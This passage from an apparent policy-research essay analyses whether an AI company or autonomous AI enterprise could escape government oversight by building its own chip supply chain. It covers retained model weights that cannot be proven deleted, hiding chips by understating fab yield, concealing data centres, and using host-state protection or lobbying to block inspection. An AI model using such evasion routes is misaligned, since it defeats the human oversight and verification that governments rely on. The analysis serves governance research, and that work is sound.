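In this table, *adequate* supply means enough for the main users, even if better products exist elsewhere.

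| Case | What was cut off | Years to adequate supply | Remaining gap | Inputs still from outside | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet chips, from 1962 | Western chips, machines and materials | Up to 23 for weapons; never for civilian computing | 5–10 years or more in 1986 | Copied designs, a few imported and smuggled goods | The state |
| South Korea's hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | Easy access to Japanese supply | Under 1 | Little | American and Taiwanese acid | Chemical companies, with state research money |
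| Japan's heavy rare earths, 2010 | Chinese supply, for a time | Not yet, after 16 | Yttrium imports down about 70% in 2026 | Chinese dysprosium and yttrium | A state agency and a trading company |
| Huawei's chips, 2020 | TSMC's fabs, later foreign memory | 3 for phones; not yet for AI | Under 4% of Nvidia's computing output in 2026 | ASML machines, foreign memory | Huawei and its partners, with state help |
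| China's lithography | ASML's EUV machines and some DUV models | Not yet | No known sales of chips printed on Chinese immersion or EUV machines | German lenses, old ASML parts | Mostly the state |
| Google's TPU, from 2015 | Nothing | 2, for training | Little in design; Google makes no chips itself | TSMC's fabs and packaging, Korean and American memory | Google |
| Terafab, from 2026 | Nothing | Production planned for 2028 | No chips yet | Nearly all machines and materials | SpaceX and Tesla |

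Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI also estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself.

Wherever a foreign government restricted supply, another state helped pay for the replacement. A state can tax the rest of its economy to cover an industry's losses for decades, and it makes the laws where its factories stand. A company can do neither, so it has to cover its losses from profits or investors' money. Japan waited 14 years for its first dysprosium from Lynas, and investors may not wait that long.

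A company could have one advantage over these states, most of which began in earnest after suppliers had cut them off. If no government is trying to stop it, a company can buy the best machines, train its staff on them and stockpile supplies before any dispute begins. AI engineers might also shorten the work. The states' record is therefore a better guide to which stages are hard than to how long a company would take.

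### Ten stages that all have to work

Suppose a company has to replace *n* stages of the supply chain and has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding at each. Its chance of replacing them all is *p*ⁿ. With ten stages and an 80% chance at each,

0.8¹⁰ = 0.11

so it would succeed 11% of the time. At 95% per stage it would succeed 60% of the time, and for even odds it would need about 93%.

Real stages differ much more than this. Almost any large company could learn to assemble servers, but nobody outside Zeiss is known to make EUV mirrors of the necessary quality. If nine stages were each 99% likely to succeed and the tenth only 20%, the company's overall chance would be 18%, and nearly all of the risk would come from the tenth. Having more parts to replace also lowers the odds. A company that had to replace 100 specialised components, with a 99% chance at each, would have only a 37%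 chance of replacing them all. An EUV machine has far more components than that, though most are much easier to make than its mirrors.

Assuming that the stages are independent probably makes the result too low. Money, good engineers and a patient owner help at every stage, so a company that succeeds at one is more likely to succeed at the next. If success at one stage guaranteed success at all the others, the chance for the whole chain would be 80% instead of 11%. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between.

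To keep its leverage, a government needs only one stage that the company can't replace, provided the government can influence that stage's supplier. If the company had an 80% chance of replacing each of ten independent stages, it would on average fail at two. But a foreign government with other priorities might control those two, as is the case with yttrium.

### Losing most of an input

The next calculation is about how much a company could still produce after losing a supplier that it had only partly replaced. Economists often describe a producer that combines several inputs with the formula

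*Y* = (Σ *aᵢxᵢ*^((*s*−1)/*s*))^(*s*/(*s*−1))

where *Y* is output, *xᵢ* is the quantity of each input and *aᵢ* is its usefulness. The *elasticity of substitution*, *s*, measures how easily one input can take another's place. If one input's price rises by 1% relative to another's, the producer uses about *s*% less of it relative to the other.

A producer that spends a fixed budget *B* as well as possible makes *Y* = *B*/*P*, where *P* is the lowest cost of a unit of output. For this formula,

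*P*^(1−*s*) = Σ *aᵢ*^*s* *pᵢ*^(1−*s*)

where *pᵢ* is each input's price. Each term in the sum, divided by the total, is the share of the budget that goes to that input. If a government cuts off inputs with a combined share of *w*, their terms disappear and the sum shrinks to (1 − *w*) of its old value. The new unit cost, *P*′, is then *P*(1 − *w*)^(1/(1−*s*)), and the fraction of output left is

*P*/*P*′ = (1 − *w*)^(1/(*s*−1))

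The table shows this fraction for several values. When *s* is 1.5, the exponent is 2, so losing inputs that made up 90% of spending leaves 0.1², or 1%, of output.

| Share of spending cut off | Output left, *s* = 1.5 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 87% |
| 85% | 2.3% | 15% | 68% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 5% | 55% |

If *s* is 1 or less, output falls to zero when any input is missing. At exactly 1, the formula becomes a product of all the inputs, so one zero makes the whole product zero. Below 1, both exponents are negative, so as an input approaches zero, its term grows without limit and the outer exponent brings output to zero.

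The three economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, use the same reasoning to measure one country's power over another. They put the target's loss at

(*β*/(*s* − 1)) × log(1/(1 − *w*))

where *β* describes returns to scale. If *β* is 1, so that doubling all inputs doubles output, this is the logarithm of the result above with the sign reversed. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, *β* is 0.8, which would leave 2.5% of output in the 90% case instead of 1%. That paper uses an elasticity of 6 between different countries' versions of most goods and services and 1.78 for financial services, where good alternatives are harder to find.

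Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's main practical conclusion in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) is that the last few percentage points of control matter most. They say a country has almost no alternative to a supplier that controls 95% of an input, but has meaningful options if the supplier controls 85%. They think this partly explains why the financial sanctions of 2022 hurt Russia less than expected. After invading Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. These systems were small by world standards but good enough to use in an emergency.

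This is encouraging for a company that hopes to escape oversight with a small supply of its own, but it depends on *s*. When *s* is 1.5, reducing the supplier's share from 95% to 85% raises the remaining output ninefold, but only to 2.3%. A country can also absorb the loss of one input better than an AI company can absorb the loss of computing, because most of a country's economy uses other inputs.

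No single elasticity fits the whole chip supply chain. Suppliers of the same chemical can replace each other fairly well once a fab has tested their products, as South Korea found with hydrogen fluoride, so the formula with *s* above 1 is more suitable within a stage. The ten-stage calculation is more suitable across the chain, because stages can't replace each other in the short run. Extra etching, for example, can't make up for missing photoresist. Spending shares can also mislead, since photoresist is only a small part of a fab's costs even though the fab can't do without it.

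Clayton and colleagues assume the target has had time to rearrange its purchases, which would take a fab months or years of testing. The first months after a cut-off would therefore be worse for the company than the formula suggests. Later years might be better if the company could expand its own production.

### A fleet of chips that nobody will replace

A company that has lost its chip suppliers still has the chips it already owns. Suppose it retires them evenly over five years and that its rivals' fleets grow 2.5-fold a year. After *t* years, its size relative to theirs will have fallen to

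(1 − *t*/5)/2.5ᵗ

of what it was.

| Years after the cut-off | Share of chips left | Size relative to rivals | The same, if no chips were retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 32% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 10% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.5% | 2.6% |

Most of the fall in relative size comes from the rivals' growth. Even if a company's chips never wore out, its relative size after two years would be only 16% of what it had been.

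The growth rate comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, total capacity would soon grow at about the same pace. Epoch AI also estimates that total capacity tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, the company's relative size after two years would be about 7% instead of 10%. Growth could also slow, which would help the company.

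Evidence on how long AI chips last is thin. Channels TV (2025) mentions a study by Meta that found an annual failure rate of 9%, which would leave 83% of a fleet working after two years. According to Goedecke, a blogger, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Chips become obsolete sooner for training leading models. Epoch AI found that five recent designs were used in the largest training runs for a median of 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years.

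A company cut off from new chips would keep its old ones running for as long as they did useful work, even after their market value had fallen. One analyst told Channels TV that investors worry about AI chips losing 85–90% of their market value within three or four years, but chips lose that value because buyers can get better ones, which this company couldn't do.

The calculation also gives a rough measure of how large a fab the company would need. To keep its fleet the same size, it would have to replace a fifth of it each year. For a fleet equal to a million Nvidia H100s, that means making 200,000 H100-equivalents a year, less than a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026. To keep up with its rivals, the company would have to make 1.7 million in the first year and increase its output 2.5-fold each year after that. Something like Huawei's supply chain could sustain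 a large AI company at a constant size, but none of the cases shows how a company could stay at the frontier without outside suppliers.

Maintaining existing computing capacity might be enough for some purposes, because algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a fleet that had shrunk to 60% after two years could still do what would once have taken a fleet more than five times its original size, if the company kept up with better methods. The company would be far more capable than before, though far behind its rivals. That might satisfy a government that wants to stay ahead of the company, but not one that thinks a certain level of ability is dangerous.

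### Why controls on chips can come too late

A developer trains a model by having it predict text and adjusting all its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, after each batch. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token (a word or part of one) takes about three times as many operations as generating one. Training on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about as many operations as generating 60 trillion. Generating that many at 100 tokens a second would take about 19,000 years, so developers spread the training over thousands of chips to finish in months.

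Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but Barnett notes that a cluster of a few can run it afterwards. If each copy needed eight processors, a company that had kept 100,000 could run 12,500 copies at once, and could still run 7,500 after two years of the retirements described above. Those 7,500 copies might well be enough to manage a business.

Older chips also suit this work better than they suit training. The research firm Alpine Macro argues that the latest hardware is often not essential for answering users' questions, and that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it originally was (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees about his company's older chips, but he has a commercial interest in selling newer ones.

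A government that stopped chip sales to such a company would therefore limit the models the company could train next, but not the one it already had. Taking that model away would be difficult because the parameters of even the largest openly available models fit into about a terabyte of storage, and training normally leaves many copies on different machines. According to Barnett, proving that a developer has deleted every copy is an unsolved problem.

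The gap between the computing needed to train a model and the computing needed to run it can change. Developers can get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, but this uses more computing, so a company that relied on it would need more chips. But a model that could do AI research might find better algorithms just by running, and the company could then train a stronger successor on the chips it already had. An autonomous AI enterprise could therefore be integrated enough to escape oversight once it owns a capable model and enough chips to run it, years before it owns a fab.

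### Will the supply chain stay concentrated?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI hardware with nuclear technology. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the chain to remain concentrated in the coming years. China's slow progress in lithography supports this expectation.

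Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees about the factories. He thinks a new way of making chips without giant fabs is unlikely soon, and that tracking new production is much easier than finding chips already sold. But he argues that governments could lose control even if the supply chain doesn't change. He lists 15 ways this might happen and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

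| Kind of failure | Examples | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Untracked chips spread too widely; production spreads to more places | Difficult to reverse |
| Training limits | Training across many small sites | Difficult to reverse |
| Training limits | Better algorithms | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains or releases one | Almost impossible to reverse |
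| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult to reverse |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections | Reversible |

He asks whether governments could halt dangerous AI development worldwide, which requires more than overseeing one company. A single missed cluster could defeat a worldwide ban, but it might matter little when supervising a firm whose main sites are well known. Some of his pathways are also speculative, and he admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is. His rating for algorithms seems right, though, because no one can make engineers forget a better method.

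The two views are compatible for the next several years. Concentration will probably continue to limit how fast a company can grow, while better algorithms reduce how much it needs to grow. But concentration helps a government only if the government can instruct the companies at the chokepoint. If an AI company became one of the three or four leading chipmakers, the industry would be just as concentrated, but the company that the government wanted to oversee would own a chokepoint.

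### Tracking chips from the factory

Several researchers want governments to follow every advanced chip from the fab to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, describe a system in which officials would record each chip through production, testing, packaging and installation. Officials would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system and would shut down any fab they could not track. Belfield suggests starting with unique serial numbers and a registry, then adding a record of who has held each chip, random audits and security features in the chip itself.

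Belfield would persuade companies to take part by making participation a condition of access to advanced chips. This is a strong incentive for a company that buys from Nvidia, but it wouldn't influence one that makes its own chips.

The proposals also pay little attention to fabs owned by AI companies. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed plans for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track production, but only three include fab inspections and only two include export controls on chipmaking equipment. These priorities made sense when every important fab belonged to a company that sold chips to others and kept sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of the eight, would rely mainly on such records to find existing chips. It assumes that even secret government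 projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

Inspectors at a company's own fab would have to count chips before anyone sold them, and yield, the share of dies that work, makes this hard. Suppose a fab processes 20,000 wafers a month, each with 65 large dies, for a total of 1.3 million dies. If the owner understated the yield by one percentage point, it could hide 13,000 working dies a month. If each were as powerful as an H100, one month's hidden dies would more than fill a data centre of 10,000 processors.

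Inspectors could reduce the problem by counting the rejects and watching the company destroy them. They could also compare the number of processors with deliveries of the high-bandwidth memory that the processors need, but this works only if another company supplies the memory. Terafab plans to make memory and do its own packaging on the same campus, so the records for processors, memory and packaging would all come from one owner.

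### Hiding a data centre or a fab

Large data centres are hard to hide because they have to get rid of heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, but the computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with this equipment stands out in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed only four, all below 3.5 megawatts.

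| Size in H100s | Power | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 megawatts | Major power lines and cooling equipment |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled machinery like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The power figure for 100,000 chips comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which also notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors that could supply that much. A determined state could therefore keep such a site off the grid, but a private company would have trouble getting a reactor without its government noticing.

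Electricity use alone doesn't identify a data centre. American officials have found 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and smelters and chip fabs also draw steady power day and night. An owner could also deliberately hide a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns, for example, that investigators would struggle to find well-guarded sites underwater. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the upper end would be hard to hide.

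Purchase records fill some of the gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. It identified the buildings that housed only about 15% of the 20.2 million, partly because it looked only for very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. If a company made its own chips, investigators would not have these purchase records and would have to rely more on satellites, electricity records and employees who talked.

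Fabs are much easier to find than data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret fab for leading AI chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity. Such a fab would also need regular deliveries of machines and chemicals from suppliers that keep records. If dangerous AI someday needed only simple chips, a smaller secret fab might become possible, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

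Secrecy is more realistic at the research stage. China kept its EUV prototype secret for most of 2025, though that project had state protection. A company might also hide a laboratory, but it could hardly hide the fab that used the results.

### When territory takes over from suppliers

Finding a fab is useful only to a government that can act against it. Clayton and colleagues point out that every government can influence firms at home through taxes and regulation. Governments need economic threats mainly for people and companies abroad, where they lack direct authority. A company that replaced its foreign suppliers would therefore escape foreign governments first. Its own government could still pass a law, send inspectors or disconnect the power.

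| Company's position | Who can act through suppliers | Who can act on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Rents its computing | The provider's government, quickly | The government where the data centre stands |
| Owns chips but still buys new ones | Chip sellers' governments, but only over future growth | Its host government |
| Owns a fab but imports machines and materials | Mostly foreign governments | Its host government |
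| Makes everything in one country | Nobody | Its host government |
| Makes everything under a protective host | Nobody | Its host government, which chooses not to |

To take over oversight from suppliers, the host government needs a law that covers companies that never buy or export a chip, and officials who can tell what a data centre is doing. President Biden's 2023 reporting order came close to meeting the first condition, but the United States now has no federal equivalent. If a company finished integrating before its government passed such a law, neither its suppliers nor the government would oversee it in the meantime.

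Even if a company made all its own inputs, foreign governments could stop buying its products, freeze its assets or cut it off from banks. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies control more than 80 or 90% of the foreign financial services that many countries use. Losing access to these services would quickly hurt a company that earns its money abroad. Refusing to buy is less effective when other countries keep buying, as China and India did with Russian oil.

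### Protection by a host state

A host government may shield the company because it wants the taxes and jobs, or because it uses the company's AI in its own military. It could then refuse to let foreign inspectors in, and foreign governments would have to pressure the state instead of the company. That might be harder. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains that a powerful country may find a private firm easier to coerce than the firm's government, because the firm gives less weight to the wider effects of giving in. Foreign governments lose that easier target once the company needs nothing from abroad.

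No AI company is known to have built its whole supply chain under a state's protection, but states have protected parts of the chip industry. China supports a former ASML engineer who lost a trade-secrets case, and the Dutch government is fighting the MATCH Act. Both governments are defending industries they consider valuable, without any persuasion from an AI-run company.

Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refused to cooperate, but would not be enough if there were many such states with many untracked chips. He also expects resistance from powerful states, which may keep AI chips at military sites and refuse to admit inspectors. Refusal isn't inevitable, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

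Political influence could have the same effect at home. A government may have the legal powers it needs but not use them, because the company pays for election campaigns or runs services that voters rely on. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own systems to sway public opinion. He cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. He considers this kind of influence reversible, but thinks society's dependence on AI would be harder to undo. A threat to disconnect a data centre is much less credible if doing so would also shut down hospitals and banks.

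A host country that protects the company also gains power over it. A fab can't move, so once the company has spent tens of billions of dollars on one, the host can demand higher taxes, a share of the business or access to its models. The next government may not want to protect the company. The company could spread its plants over several countries so that no single host could shut it down, but wafers, memory and machines would then have to cross borders, and each of those governments could require an export licence.
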